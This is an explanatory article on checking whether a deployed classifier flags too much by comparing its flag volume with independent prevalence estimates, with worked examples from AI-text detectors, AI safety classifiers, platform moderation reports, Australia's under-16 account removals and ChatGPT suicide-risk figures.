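# Checking a Deployed Classifier's Flag Volume Against Independent Prevalence Estimates

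## What the check compares and what counts as overreach

A classifier is a program that examines cases (accounts, essays, posts or chatbot requests) one at a time and flags those it assigns to a target class, such as fake accounts or AI-written essays. People outside the organisation that runs it can seldom inspect individual flags, but they can often find out how many there are, and sometimes a separate source estimates how many real cases exist. Comparing the two numbers gives a rough audit. If the flags far outnumber the real cases, many flags must be wrong.

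Suppose a social network's system for detecting fake accounts examines 1,000,000 accounts and flags 20,000. An outside study that did not use the system estimates that 5,000 of those accounts are fake. The flag rate, f, is the share of examined cases that the classifier flags, here 2%. Prevalence, or the base rate, π, is the share of examined cases that belong to the target class under a stated definition, here 0.5%.

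These totals fill the margins of a two-by-two table. The inner cells also depend on how many of the fakes the system caught, which the outsider doesn't know. If it caught 4,000, for example, the other three inner cells follow by subtraction.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Genuine accounts | 16,000 | 979,000 | 995,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

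With the inner cells in place, the remaining measures are simple divisions.

| Measure | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (r) | share of true cases that the classifier flags; "sensitivity" in medicine | 4,000 / 5,000 = 80% |
| False positive rate (φ) | share of non-cases that the classifier flags; one minus "specificity" | 16,000 / 995,000 = 1.6% |
| Precision | share of flags that are right | 4,000 / 20,000 = 20% |
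| Flag-to-prevalence ratio (f/π) | flags per true case | 2% / 0.5% = 4 |

The ratio of 4 also equals recall divided by precision (80% over 20%), whatever the inner cells contain. Recall is correct flags divided by true cases, and precision is correct flags divided by all flags, so the correct flags cancel, leaving all flags divided by true cases. The outsider therefore knows that recall is four times precision without knowing either one. If the system had caught only 500 fakes, recall would be 10% and precision 2.5%, with the same totals. Given those totals, at most 5,000 of the 20,000 flags can be right, but many lower numbers are also possible.

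### The base-rate effect

There are 199 genuine accounts for every fake one, so if a system catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags only 1.6% of genuine accounts, four in five of its flags are still wrong. Even that small share of genuine accounts outnumbers the fakes it catches.

The same classifier can have high or low precision depending on how common the target class is in the data. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026), a paper on the mathematics of AI-text detection, gives the example of a hypothetical detector with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate. In a batch of 10,000 essays of which 1% are AI-written, it flags 95 of the 100 AI essays and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so its precision is about 16%. If half the essays are AI-written, the same detector flags 4,750 AI essays and 250 human ones, so its precision is 95%.

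The general relation, which *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives for diagnostic tests, splits the flag rate into flags on true cases and flags on everyone else:

f = rπ + φ(1 − π)

Dividing through by π turns it into a formula for the flag-to-prevalence ratio:

f/π = r + φ(1 − π)/π

The last fraction is the number of non-cases per true case. At 1% prevalence it is 99, so Schnell's detector produces 0.95 + 0.05 × 99 = 5.9 flags per AI essay. At 0.1% it is 999, and the detector produces about 51 flags per AI essay. This tenfold drop in prevalence lowers the flag rate only from 5.9% to 5.1%. When the target class is rare, the flag count therefore mostly measures the false positive rate and contains very little information about the number of real cases. A high ratio of flags to true cases describes a classifier's performance on a particular population,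 and the same classifier may do well on another.

At 50% prevalence, the detector flags exactly half the essays, so the ratio of flag rate to prevalence is 1, yet 250 human writers face a false accusation. The count comes out right because the detector also misses 250 AI essays. Forman (2005) pointed out in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification* that even a mediocre classifier can produce an accurate count if its false positives and misses happen to balance. A match between flag rate and prevalence is therefore weak evidence that the individual flags are right.

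Recall and the false positive rate often change with the population, although this arithmetic assumes they don't. A false positive rate depends on both the classifier and the material on which it was measured. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 human-written English essays by non-native speakers. The detectors flagged 61.3% of them on average. By contrast, Jiang and colleagues built detectors specifically for graduate admissions essays and reported near-perfect discrimination, with no sign of a disadvantage for non-native writers.

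### Error and breadth

Overreach means flagging cases that should not be flagged, and it can happen in two ways. The classifier may make a mistake, flagging a real person's account even though everyone agrees on what a fake account is. Or it may apply a broader definition than the one its operator announced. For example, the network might promise to find "fake accounts" while the people who label its training data count any account that posts on a schedule as fake. The system could then apply the labelers' definition without error, and at least 15,000 of its 20,000 flags would still be wrong under the definition on the network's help page.

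Comparing totals cannot show whether a classifier produced 20,000 flags against 5,000 cases because it made errors or because it correctly applied too broad a rule. Better training data or a stricter threshold can reduce errors, but if the rule is too broad, the operator needs to narrow it or at least acknowledge that it is broad.

A recent case shows how hard it can be to separate a classifier's errors from the effects of a deliberately broad rule. When Anthropic launched its language model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it put separate classifiers in front of the model to catch requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, along with attempts to copy the model's abilities. If a classifier fires, a less capable model answers instead, which the company calls a fallback. Anthropic reported that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. Would-be attackers presumably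 account for far less than 5% of sessions, so an outsider might well suspect a large excess of flags. Some of that excess could be intended, however, because Anthropic had deliberately routed most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model, and had said so. A fallback on a homework question about cells was correct under that rule, even though it did nothing to prevent misuse.

Two months later Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Staff had rewritten the classifier's rules to exempt benign uses and then retrained it. The announcement attributes the drop to both the new rules and the classifier's improved ability to make fine distinctions, but does not say how much each contributed. It also uses "false positives" for both error and breadth. In one passage the term means cases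 where a classifier fires on out-of-scope content, and later it means low-risk requests inside a "safety margin" that the company blocks on purpose. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the fallback intentionally, so a working virologist will keep encountering it however accurate the classifier becomes.

Only the errors count as overreach if flags are judged against the boundary Anthropic announced, but nearly everything the broad rule caught at launch probably counts if they are judged against actual misuse. A company that announced a filter for bioweapons but quietly ran one for biology would be in a much worse position, even though its flag totals could be the same.

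### Who sees totals and who sees flags

The comparison is best suited to people who have little information beyond totals: journalists, academic researchers, regulators who have not yet used stronger powers, and people whose accounts or essays the system has flagged. Those who have been flagged know their own case well but know nothing about the others. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that users had seen benign requests trip the filter and some sessions stop mid-task. Reports like these establish that false flags exist, but not whether they make up one in a hundred flags or nine in ten. A flag total and a prevalence figure help estimate that share.

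An operator can do far better by reading a sample of its own flags. If the network in the example drew 400 flags at random and had people judge them, it would know its precision to within about four percentage points. The reviewers would also see why each wrong flag was wrong, so they could separate error from breadth. Recall is harder to measure because the missed fakes are among 980,000 unflagged accounts, and a random sample of 10,000 of those would contain only about ten. Still, the operator can pay for a bigger sample. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days and says one reason is to find and reduce false positives.

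Operators rarely publish what they learn. Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, shows what an outsider can infer without that information. In late 2024, Meta's enforcement actions against adult nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled from one quarter to the next, to 66.6 million. Users might have posted more forbidden material, Meta's systems might have caught a larger share of it, or the systems might have started blocking innocent posts. The number of appeals stayed level while successful appeals more than doubled, which suggests at least some wrongful blocking. Precision can't be calculated from these figures, because many people whose posts Meta wrongly blocks never appeal. An independent estimate of how much forbidden material users posted in each quarter would have tested the first explanation directly, but it could not have distinguished between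 the other two. Experts commissioned by Facebook asked the company in 2019 to publish precision and recall, and Davy notes that it still had not done so more than six years later.

Law has improved access to totals more than access to flags. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report on their moderation, and the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) presents the first standardised reports as a way for civil society and regulators to hold platforms accountable. The Commission says the reports must include the number of items taken down and the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation. The accuracy and error figures would help considerably if platforms reported them usefully, but Davy judges what they have supplied so far "essentially meaningless". The Act also lets vetted researchers apply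 for internal data, but this route opened too recently to have produced much.

The totals also have defects. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) covers all of the some 630 million records that eight large social media platforms filed in the Act's public database during the second half of 2025. Each record describes one moderation action but does not let a reader trace the post or user, so researchers can count the actions but cannot check any of them. All eight platforms had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness. X filed almost nothing for the first 56 days, and its median delay over the half-year was about a month, so a monthly count by filing date would be very inaccurate.

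Even the number of users, a natural denominator for a per-person rate, can be unreliable. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, but Trujillo and colleagues could find at most 28.5 million possible users after adding up residents, businesses and tourists.

### Origins in epidemiology and machine learning

Epidemiologists faced the same problem with screening tests long before websites were moderated. A test gives some healthy people a positive result and some sick people a negative one, so the share of people who test positive is not the same as the share who are sick. Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) called the frequency of positive tests a bad estimate of prevalence and provided the correction now named after them. The difference can be large. In a worked example from Edwards, Zivich and colleagues' *The Rogan-Gladen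 estimator for outcome misclassification* (2026), 5.3% of a group of pregnant women in East Africa tested positive for HIV, but the corrected estimate of prevalence is 2.4%.

Machine learning researchers started with classifiers and came to the same problem when they needed reliable counts. In 2005, Forman, at Hewlett-Packard's research laboratory, gave the name "quantification" to the task of estimating how many cases belong to a class, as opposed to labelling each case. According to Firat (2016), in *Unified Framework for Quantification*, the company wanted to track how common various customer support problems were over time, and the method dates back to at least 1966. Esuli, Moreo and Sebastiani (2021), in *LeQua@CLEF2022*, describe the users of quantification as people who want to characterise the whole set of cases and have no interest in finding particular ones.

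In both traditions, researchers measure how often the test or classifier errs, observe the flag rate, and solve for the unknown prevalence, π. An auditor of overreach uses the same equation, f = rπ + φ(1 − π), but takes π from an outside source to learn about r and φ. Because one equation can't determine two unknowns, the comparison alone puts limits on the classifier's errors but doesn't give an exact error rate.

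## What a flag rate and a prevalence figure can prove

The flag rate f and the prevalence π limit the share t of all cases that are both true and flagged, but don't determine it. This share can't be larger than either total, so t ≤ min(f, π). It must also be above zero when the two totals add up to more than 100%. If a system flags 60% of accounts and 70% of accounts are fake, the totals add up to 130%, so at least 30% of accounts must be both flagged and fake. In general, t ≥ max(0, f + π − 1).

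False flags are whatever remains of the flags after subtracting t. As a share of all cases examined, they must lie in this range:

max(0, f − π) ≤ false flags ≤ min(f, 1 − π)

Since correct flags can't outnumber true cases, precision is at most π/f whenever the flag rate exceeds prevalence.

For the social network with a million accounts, f is 2% and π is 0.5%. It therefore has 20,000 flags but only 5,000 fake accounts, so at least 15,000 flags are false and precision is at most 25%. This follows without any assumption about how the system works or what kind of mistakes it makes. The totals are also consistent with the system catching no fakes, in which case all 20,000 flags would be false.

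Dividing the same range by the 995,000 genuine accounts gives a false positive rate between 1.51% and 2.01%. The outsider therefore knows this rate to within half a percentage point, but knows only that precision is between 0 and 25%. When the target class is rare, the flag rate approximates the false positive rate.

Britain's Office for National Statistics used this fact in its Covid-19 infection survey, in which hundreds of thousands of tests over the summer of 2020 produced very few positives. ONS's *Accuracy and confidence* (2021) put the specificity of the results at no less than 99.995%, which means at most one false positive for every 20,000 uninfected people tested. But the same post explained the figure as one error in every 20,000 positive results. That is a claim about precision, which a low count of positives can't support. If nobody had been infected that summer, every positive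 would have been false and the specificity figure would still have been correct.

Rapid tests in English schools show how much the false positive rate can differ from the share of positives that are false. Wolf, Hulmes and Hopkins (2021), in *Lateral flow device specificity in phase 4 (post-marketing) surveillance*, counted 2,332 positives among 999,353 tests, so the false positive rate was at most about 0.23%. But about one in five of the positives that had a follow-up laboratory test came back negative.

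### An old result about voters

Duncan and Davis published these bounds in 1953 for what social scientists call ecological inference, which means working out how individuals behave from totals for the areas where they live. *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* (Jiang, King and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a voting precinct where the racial make-up and vote totals are public, but how each group voted is not. The paper gives a formula for the range of a candidate's possible support among voters outside a particular group. Replacing the candidate's vote share with the flag rate, and the group's share of the precinct with prevalence, gives the range for the false positive rate.

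An auditor cannot narrow these bounds without a fact or assumption beyond the totals. Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025) state in *Monotone Ecological Inference* that the bounds are "sharp", meaning that for every value inside the range, some possible population has that value and fits the observed totals.

Some assumptions help very little. If the auditor assumes that the social network's system flags fake accounts at a higher rate than genuine ones, its precision must be above the 0.5% that random flagging would achieve. That guarantees only that more than 100 of the 20,000 flags are right. An assumption helped more when Elzayn and colleagues studied the gap in Covid-19 vaccination rates between Democrats and Republicans. They assumed that differences between counties ran in the same direction as differences within them, which made the range about 67% narrower. For a classifier, the most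 useful extra fact is usually recall.

### Why a match proves so little

The flag-to-prevalence ratio, which equals recall divided by precision, makes it easier to see what the totals leave open:

f/π = r / precision

Weather forecasters routinely compute this ratio and call it frequency bias. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide that meteorologists maintain, warns that the ratio compares only frequencies and does not measure how well forecasts match what happened. In the guide's made-up example, forecasters predict rain on 120 days of a year in which it rains on 105. The ratio is 1.14, which is close to 1, even though 38 of the 120 rain forecasts were wrong and the forecasters missed 23 rainy days. The two totals alone prove only that at least 15 of the rain forecasts were wrong.

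CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, describes a diagram from Roebber (2009) that plots recall against precision. All systems with the same ratio fall on one straight line through the origin. When the ratio is 1, this line is the diagonal, which runs from a system that gets nothing right to one that gets everything right.

If a classifier's flag rate equals the prevalence, its recall equals its precision, but both could be low. Suppose 1% of a million accounts are fake, and a system has 20% recall and 20% precision. It flags 10,000 accounts, the same as the number of fakes, but only 2,000 of those accounts are fake. The other 8,000 belong to genuine users, and the system misses 8,000 fakes. Its operator could truthfully report that the flag volume agrees with independent estimates, even though four in five flags are wrong.

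A match between the flag rate and prevalence is somewhat more informative when the target class is common. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (dos Reis, de Sousa and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with 1,500 cases, of which 1,000 belong to the target class. The classifier also flags 1,000, because its 170 false flags offset its 170 misses. Only 500 cases are outside the class, so at least 500 of the flags must be correct and precision must be at least 50% (it is 83%). But if a classifier flags 10,000 of a million accounts and 10,000 are fake, every flag could be wrong.

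A match at one level of prevalence can also disappear when prevalence changes. If recall and the false positive rate stay fixed, the flag rate is a linear function of prevalence, f = φ + (r − φ)π, and unless the classifier is perfect, this line can equal π at only one point. As dos Reis and colleagues show, the error in the count grows in proportion to the distance of prevalence from that point. If the share of fakes in the million-account example fell from 1% to 0.5%, the system would still flag about 0.9% of accounts, and the ratio would rise to 1.8. A match that lasts through a large, real change in prevalence is thus much better evidence than a single match. This reasoning assumes that the error rates stayed the same throughout, which is a strong assumption for a system whose operator keeps adjusting it.

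Two maps can show the same area of forest but put the forests in different places. Pontius (2000) therefore separated errors of quantity from errors of location when comparing maps, and *Death to Kappa* (Pontius and Millones, 2011) recommends reporting "quantity disagreement" and "allocation disagreement" separately. In the original example, where the social network catches 4,000 of 5,000 fakes, it misjudges 17,000 accounts (16,000 false flags and 1,000 misses). Quantity disagreement is the difference between the totals, which is 15,000. The other 2,000 errors are allocation disagreement, because each of the 1,000 missed fakes can be paired with a genuine account that was flagged instead. An outsider who has only the two totals can calculate only quantity disagreement. In the matching example, that is zero, even though there are 16,000 errors, all of them allocation disagreement.

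### Excess and shortfall are not symmetrical

The number of false flags minus the number of missed cases always equals the number of flags minus the number of true cases. If there are more flags than true cases, the number of false flags is therefore at least the difference. If there are fewer, the system missed at least that difference in true cases, but we can't tell from the shortfall whether the flags it did produce are correct.

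If the social network had 5,000 fake accounts and flagged only 1,000 accounts, it would have missed at least 4,000 fakes, and its recall would be at most 20%. We can't conclude from the low flag count that the system is cautious, because the 1,000 flags could all be right or all be wrong.

When a classifier flags fewer cases than exist, its flags may or may not be reliable. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that flags mislabelled images in training data. In one test, 39.4% of the images had wrong labels. The method flagged 28.9% of the images, and at least 93% of those flags were right. *Disease misclassification in electronic healthcare database studies* (Bollaerts, Rekkas and colleagues, 2020) gives a hospital example with more false flags. An algorithm looked for pneumonia cases in the billing records of 10,828 emergency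 visits and flagged 219, while doctors' notes confirmed 272. These totals prove that the algorithm missed at least 53 cases, but it actually missed about 95, and about 42 of its flags were false.

An operator accused of overreach therefore can't clear itself by pointing out that it flags fewer cases than experts believe exist.

### Adding recall

Once recall is known, the two totals determine everything else. Bollaerts and colleagues give the formulas, which in the notation used here are:

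precision = rπ/f

φ = (f − rπ)/(1 − π)

Recall of 80% gives the 20% precision and 1.6% false positive rate of the original example. Other values of recall give very different precision from the same totals:

| Recall | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5,000 | 15,000 | 25% | 1.51% |
| 80% | 4,000 | 16,000 | 20% | 1.61% |
| 50% | 2,500 | 17,500 | 12.5% | 1.76% |
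| 10% | 500 | 19,500 | 2.5% | 1.96% |

The recall figure will often come from the operator, which has a reason to exaggerate it. In the formula, higher recall means more correct flags and therefore higher precision, so an auditor who accepts an inflated figure will understate the number of false flags. If the calculation still shows overreach, that finding is more credible because the error favours the operator.

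The ratio can also show that two claims can't both be true. Suppose the network says that 90% of its flags are right. With four flags per fake account, recall would have to be 4 × 90% = 360%, but recall can't exceed 100%. Either the claim or the prevalence estimate is wrong, or the two sides define "fake" differently. For the claim to be possible, at least 1.8% of accounts would have to be fake, more than three times the outside estimate. When prevalence is disputed, the central question is whether a figure that high is plausible.

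### When prevalence is a range

So far we have treated prevalence as a single number, but an independent estimate nearly always has a margin of error. Suppose the 0.5% came from a study that drew 2,000 accounts at random and found 10 fakes. The usual 95% confidence interval then runs from about 0.24% to 0.92%.

The guaranteed number of false flags must be calculated from the upper end of the prevalence interval, the assumption most favourable to the classifier. At 0.92% there would be 9,200 fakes, so at least 10,800 of the 20,000 flags are false, or 54%. The central estimate would have given 75%, and the lower end 88%, but reporting "at least 75% of flags are wrong" would overstate what the study proved. If flags fall short of the estimated prevalence, the guaranteed number of missed cases must be calculated from the lower end. If the interval contains the flag rate, the totals prove neither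 false flags nor misses.

*Frequency Bias (B or FBI)*, EUMeTrain's training page for weather forecasters, points out that the ratio becomes unstable when true cases are few. Over this interval, the ratio ranges from 2.2 to 8.3. A headline that the system flags "four accounts for every fake one" is based on ten fakes in a sample, and a few more or fewer would have changed the ratio a great deal.

The flag rate usually needs no such treatment, since it comes from a full count. If an auditor has estimated it from a sample, the guarantee should use the lower end of its range and the upper end of the prevalence range. This is slightly more cautious than necessary, because both estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the unhelpful direction at once. *Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification* (2023), which presents a method for evaluating classifiers without labelled test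 data, handles sampling error more formally by deriving confidence intervals for the bounds on precision and recall.

Uncertainty about prevalence affects some measures more than others. In the pneumonia example, Bollaerts and colleagues treated the algorithm's precision as known and varied prevalence from 2% to 3%. Recall then ranged from 54.4% to 81.6%, while specificity stayed at 99.6%. To combine several uncertain inputs, they draw each one at random from its own distribution, discard combinations that imply an impossible result (such as recall above 100%), and look at the spread of the remaining results. Their software reports how many draws it discarded. If it discarded most of them, the inputs probably contradict each other, and the auditor should find out why before trusting the rest.

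None of these intervals accounts for bias in the study. If the people who checked the 2,000 accounts failed to recognise the more convincing fakes, true prevalence could be above 0.92%, in which case the guarantee would fail.

In the 2020 United States census, comparing the national total with a range of independent estimates did not prove a net error in either direction. To check its count, the Census Bureau prepared three estimates of the population from birth, migration, Medicare and other records. The Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases Estimates of Undercount and Overcount in the 2020 Census* (2022) reports that the count was 0.22% above the lowest estimate and 1.21% below the highest.

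### Errors that cancel between groups

The Bureau estimated from a separate follow-up survey that the same census had a net undercount of only 0.24%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But about 2.2% of the count, or some 7 million records, were duplicates or otherwise erroneous, and there were 18.8 million omissions, some of which the Bureau had covered by adding imputed people to the total. The census also had a net undercount of 4.99% for Hispanic residents and 3.30% for Black residents, and a net overcount of 1.64% for non-Hispanic white residents. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) argues that a census with a nearly correct total but large differences between groups could be less equitable than one that missed 1–2% of every group.

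A classifier's totals can hide errors in the same way, and splitting them by group can bring some of these errors to light. Suppose a platform's users write in two languages:

| | Flags | True cases | Proven false flags | Proven misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1,000 | 400 | 600 | 0 |
| Group B | 200 | 800 | 0 | 600 |
| Both, from totals only | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |
| Both, adding the groups | 1,200 | 1,200 | 600 | 600 |

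The overall flag rate matches the overall prevalence exactly, yet at least half of all flags are false, and the provably false ones are all in group A. Missed cases in group B don't make any of those flags correct.

Elzayn and colleagues build their bounds this way, computing the limits for each neighbourhood and adding them up. If the figures are exact, splitting into groups can raise the guaranteed number of false flags but never lower it. Splitting helps most when the groups differ sharply in prevalence or in how often the system flags them. If a group contains no true cases, such as essays written before chatbots existed, every flag is false and the auditor can count them.

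Splitting has a drawback when the prevalence figures are estimates. Imagine 100 groups, each with exactly as many flags as true cases. Sampling error would put the prevalence estimate below the flag rate in roughly half of them, and an auditor who added up these apparent excesses would mistake sampling error for proof of false flags. Using the upper end of each group's interval reduces the problem, but with 100 groups and ordinary 95% intervals, a few upper ends will still be too low by chance. To be 95% confident of the whole sum, the auditor would need about 99.95% confidence in each group's upper limit. Such limits are far above the estimates, especially for small groups, so the auditor can often prove more false flags with a few large groups chosen in advance than with a hundred small ones.

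## Matching the units, population and period of the two figures

All of these guarantees assume that the flag rate and the prevalence estimate describe the same cases. Published figures rarely do. An operator counts whatever its system acts on, a survey counts whatever people can report about themselves, and the two often cover different places and periods. Before subtracting one figure from the other, an auditor has to work through five steps:

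1. Choose a unit (people, accounts, items such as posts, or views of those items) and convert both figures to it.
2. Limit both figures to the population that the classifier examined.
3. Set one time window, and decide whether to count every case in existence or only new ones.
4. Compare the two definitions of a case, including the threshold at which the classifier flags one.
5. Remove duplicates, so that each unit counts once.

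Duplicates are handled last because the earlier choices determine what a duplicate is. A child's second Instagram account is a duplicate if the unit is the child, but not if the unit is the account. If a system flags the same user in March and in June, that user is one case in a yearly count but two cases when quarterly counts are added together.

A mismatch of units alone can make a classifier appear to flag too much. Suppose 1% of a platform's posts are spam, but each spam post gets only a tenth as many views as an ordinary post. Spam then makes up about 0.1% of views. A perfect classifier would flag 1% of posts, but comparing that with spam's share of views would suggest that nine in ten flags were false.

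### Australia's under-16 rule

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. The online safety regulator, eSafety, focused on ten platforms, including YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat, Instagram and Facebook. In January 2026, eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* reported that companies had removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December.

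In Biometric Update's *Australian age assurance law prompts removal of 4.7M underage accounts*, eSafety commissioner Julie Inman Grant compares the 4.7 million accounts with Australia's 2.5 million people aged 8 to 15. She meant this as a sign of success, but someone who suspected the platforms of overreach could use the same numbers to claim that at least 2.2 million of the accounts can't have belonged to children.

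That claim would be wrong, because one child can have many accounts. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance update, warns that the 4.7 million figure is a count of accounts, not users, and that some of the accounts may have been inactive. The figure therefore can't be compared directly with a count of children.

To convert a count of children into a count of accounts, an auditor needs to know how many of the children had accounts and on how many platforms. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 twice, in November and December 2025, before the rule took effect, and in March and April 2026. The children came from online panels, only some of which used random sampling, and quotas kept the sample broadly representative. In the first survey, 52.4% had their own account on at least one of the ten platforms and had used that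 platform in the previous four weeks.

If the same share applied to all 2.5 million children, about 1.3 million would have had accounts, and the platforms would have removed about 3.6 accounts for each of them. The survey also gives the share of children with an account on each platform. Added together, these come to 136 accounts per 100 children, or about 2.6 platforms per account holder. This allows a closer match:

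| What the 4.7 million is compared with | Estimated number | Removed accounts for each |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 8 to 15 | 2.5 million | 1.9 |
| Children with at least one account | 1.3 million | 3.6 |
| Child-platform pairs, used in the past four weeks | 3.4 million | 1.4 |
| Child-platform pairs, used in the past 12 months | 3.7 million | 1.3 |

A child with accounts on TikTok and YouTube counts as two child-platform pairs, however many accounts the child has on each. The excess is much smaller when measured in pairs, and second accounts and forgotten ones could easily explain it.

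This arithmetic is only illustrative. The survey covered ages 10 to 15, but the population figure covers ages 8 to 15. Eight-year-olds are presumably less likely to have accounts than fifteen-year-olds, so the true number of account holders aged 8 to 15 is probably below 1.3 million. However, the rule also applies to children under eight, whom neither figure includes.

eSafety also surveyed 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15, which is the right age range. Of these parents, 49.7% reported that their child had an account before the rule took effect. That would mean about 1.2 million account holders and 3.8 removed accounts each, so correcting the age range makes little difference here.

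### What happened to the accounts

The second survey of children makes the 4.7 million harder to explain, because 42.1% of children still had at least one account. Hardly any would have had one if the platforms had removed 4.7 million accounts that children were actively using and the children had not replaced them. Scaled up to 2.5 million children, the survey results imply that the number of account holders fell by only about 260,000 and the number of child-platform pairs by about 630,000.

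Of the children who had accounts before the new law, 34.7% told eSafety that a platform had closed at least one of their accounts because of the law. That would be a little under half a million children nationally, or roughly one child for every ten accounts removed.

The great majority of the removed accounts must therefore have been accounts that children weren't using, extra accounts on the same platform, accounts that children soon replaced, or other people's accounts. Replacement seems to explain little, because only 8.5% of the children who still had an account told the regulator that they had opened a new one after a platform deactivated the old one. That is about 90,000 children nationally.

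Unused accounts could explain far more, and removing them was correct under the law. eSafety argues that if platforms had removed only active accounts, children with several accounts could have switched to an inactive one. It adds that a single account sometimes gives access to several of a company's services, in which case the company had to block the restricted service even for children who had never tried to use it. A survey of which platforms children use would miss all of these accounts.

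Some of the accounts may also have belonged to people aged 16 or over. eSafety received some complaints about this but found no sign of a widespread problem on any platform. This is weak evidence because an adult whose account is removed by mistake may pass an age check and get it back without contacting a regulator. Knowing when each removed account was last active would help a lot. The regulator has demanded information from the platforms but said in March that it would not publish platform-level figures while its investigations continued.

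Platforms also missed many children despite the high removal total. eSafety asked children who still had accounts why, and they could give more than one reason. Of these children, 50.2% said a platform had not yet asked them to verify their age, 37.1% had an account that listed their age as 16 or above, and 18.2% said an age check had got their age wrong. Deliberate evasion was less common, with 12.0% using a trick such as make-up or someone else's ID and 7.4% using a VPN, which can hide a user's country.

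The before-and-after comparison also depends on whom the regulator asked. Parents reported a much larger fall in account holding, from 49.7% to 31.3%, than children did. The surveys covered different ages and weeks, so their results needn't agree, but parents may also not know about their children's accounts. Among parents whose children had used social media in the previous four weeks, the share unaware of it rose from 23.3% to 33.3% between the two surveys of families. An auditor who relied on parents to estimate how many underage accounts remain would probably get too low a figure, and the number of flags in any later round of removals would then look too high by comparison.

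The two figures must also use the same definition. In the first survey, 85.9% of children had used at least one of the platforms, but only 52.4% had their own account, since some watch without logging in or borrow a relative's account. The law restricts accounts, not use, so only the 52.4% is a prevalence estimate for this classifier.

### A weekly share and a yearly share

The time window is harder to match when cases come and go. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the ChatGPT users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent.

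The US National Survey on Drug Use and Health, which asks more than 60,000 people about the past year, is a natural source for comparison. SAMHSA, the federal agency that runs it, reports that 1.8% of adults made a suicide plan in 2025, twelve times OpenAI's figure (SAMHSA, 2026). Someone who treated OpenAI's figure as a flag rate and the survey's as a prevalence would conclude that OpenAI's system misses at least 92% of the people it should detect.

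But a person who shows signs in one week of March belongs in the yearly figure and in only one of the 52 weekly figures. Suppose the same people use ChatGPT every week of the year, and each affected person shows signs in k of those weeks. Then:

yearly share = 52 × weekly share / k

With a weekly share of 0.15%, the yearly share depends heavily on k:

| Weeks in which an affected user shows signs (k) | Share of users affected during the year |
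|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% |
| 4.3 | 1.8% |
| 12 | 0.65% |
| 52 | 0.15% |

OpenAI's figure would match the survey's if affected users showed signs in about four weeks of the year. If they showed signs in only one week, the system would be flagging over four times as many people over the year as the survey estimates, and if they showed signs every week, it would be flagging a twelfth as many. OpenAI did not publish the number of weeks, so we can't tell from the two figures whether the system flags too many people or too few relative to the survey. To make the figures comparable, either OpenAI would have to count distinct users over a full year, or the survey would have to ask about the past week.

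Even if the time windows matched, the populations would still differ, because ChatGPT has users all over the world and the survey covers the United States. The rate also varies with age. SAMHSA found that 5.1% of 12- to 17-year-olds had made a suicide plan, nearly three times the adult share.

Definitions may be the hardest part to match. The survey asks people what they thought and did, while OpenAI looks for signs in what users type. Many people who make a suicide plan presumably never mention it to a chatbot, and someone writing a crime novel might set off a detector. It also isn't obvious which survey question to use. In the same year, 5.3% of adults had serious thoughts of suicide, 1.8% made a plan and 0.9% attempted suicide. "Potential suicidal planning or intent" could reasonably include some people who had serious thoughts but no plan. Using 5.3% instead of 1.8% would roughly triple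 the prevalence.

OpenAI also reports a third figure, that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. The 0.15% figure is a share of users and covers only explicit indicators of planning or intent. Because the definitions differ, dividing one figure by the other would not give the number of worrying messages per affected user.

The company warns that the estimates could change materially as its definitions and methods develop, and says in a footnote that it accepts some false positives to achieve useful recall. The post does not explain whether the 0.15% includes those false positives or has been corrected for them. For now, the yearly survey can't be used to check the weekly figure, although it gives a sense of how common the underlying problem is.

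### Accumulated cases and new ones

How long cases last also matters when an operator first switches a classifier on. The first sweep finds the stock of cases that have built up over years, while later sweeps mostly find the flow of new cases.

Between mid-December and the start of March, Australian platforms blocked a little over 300,000 more accounts, which eSafety describes as a mix of new accounts, attempts to create them, and older accounts that the first sweep had missed. At that pace they would block about 1.4 million a year. Extrapolating from the 4.7 million removed in the first half of December would instead give about 113 million a year, which is absurd. The 4.7 million should be compared with the number of underage accounts that existed in December, and the later removals with the number that children open.

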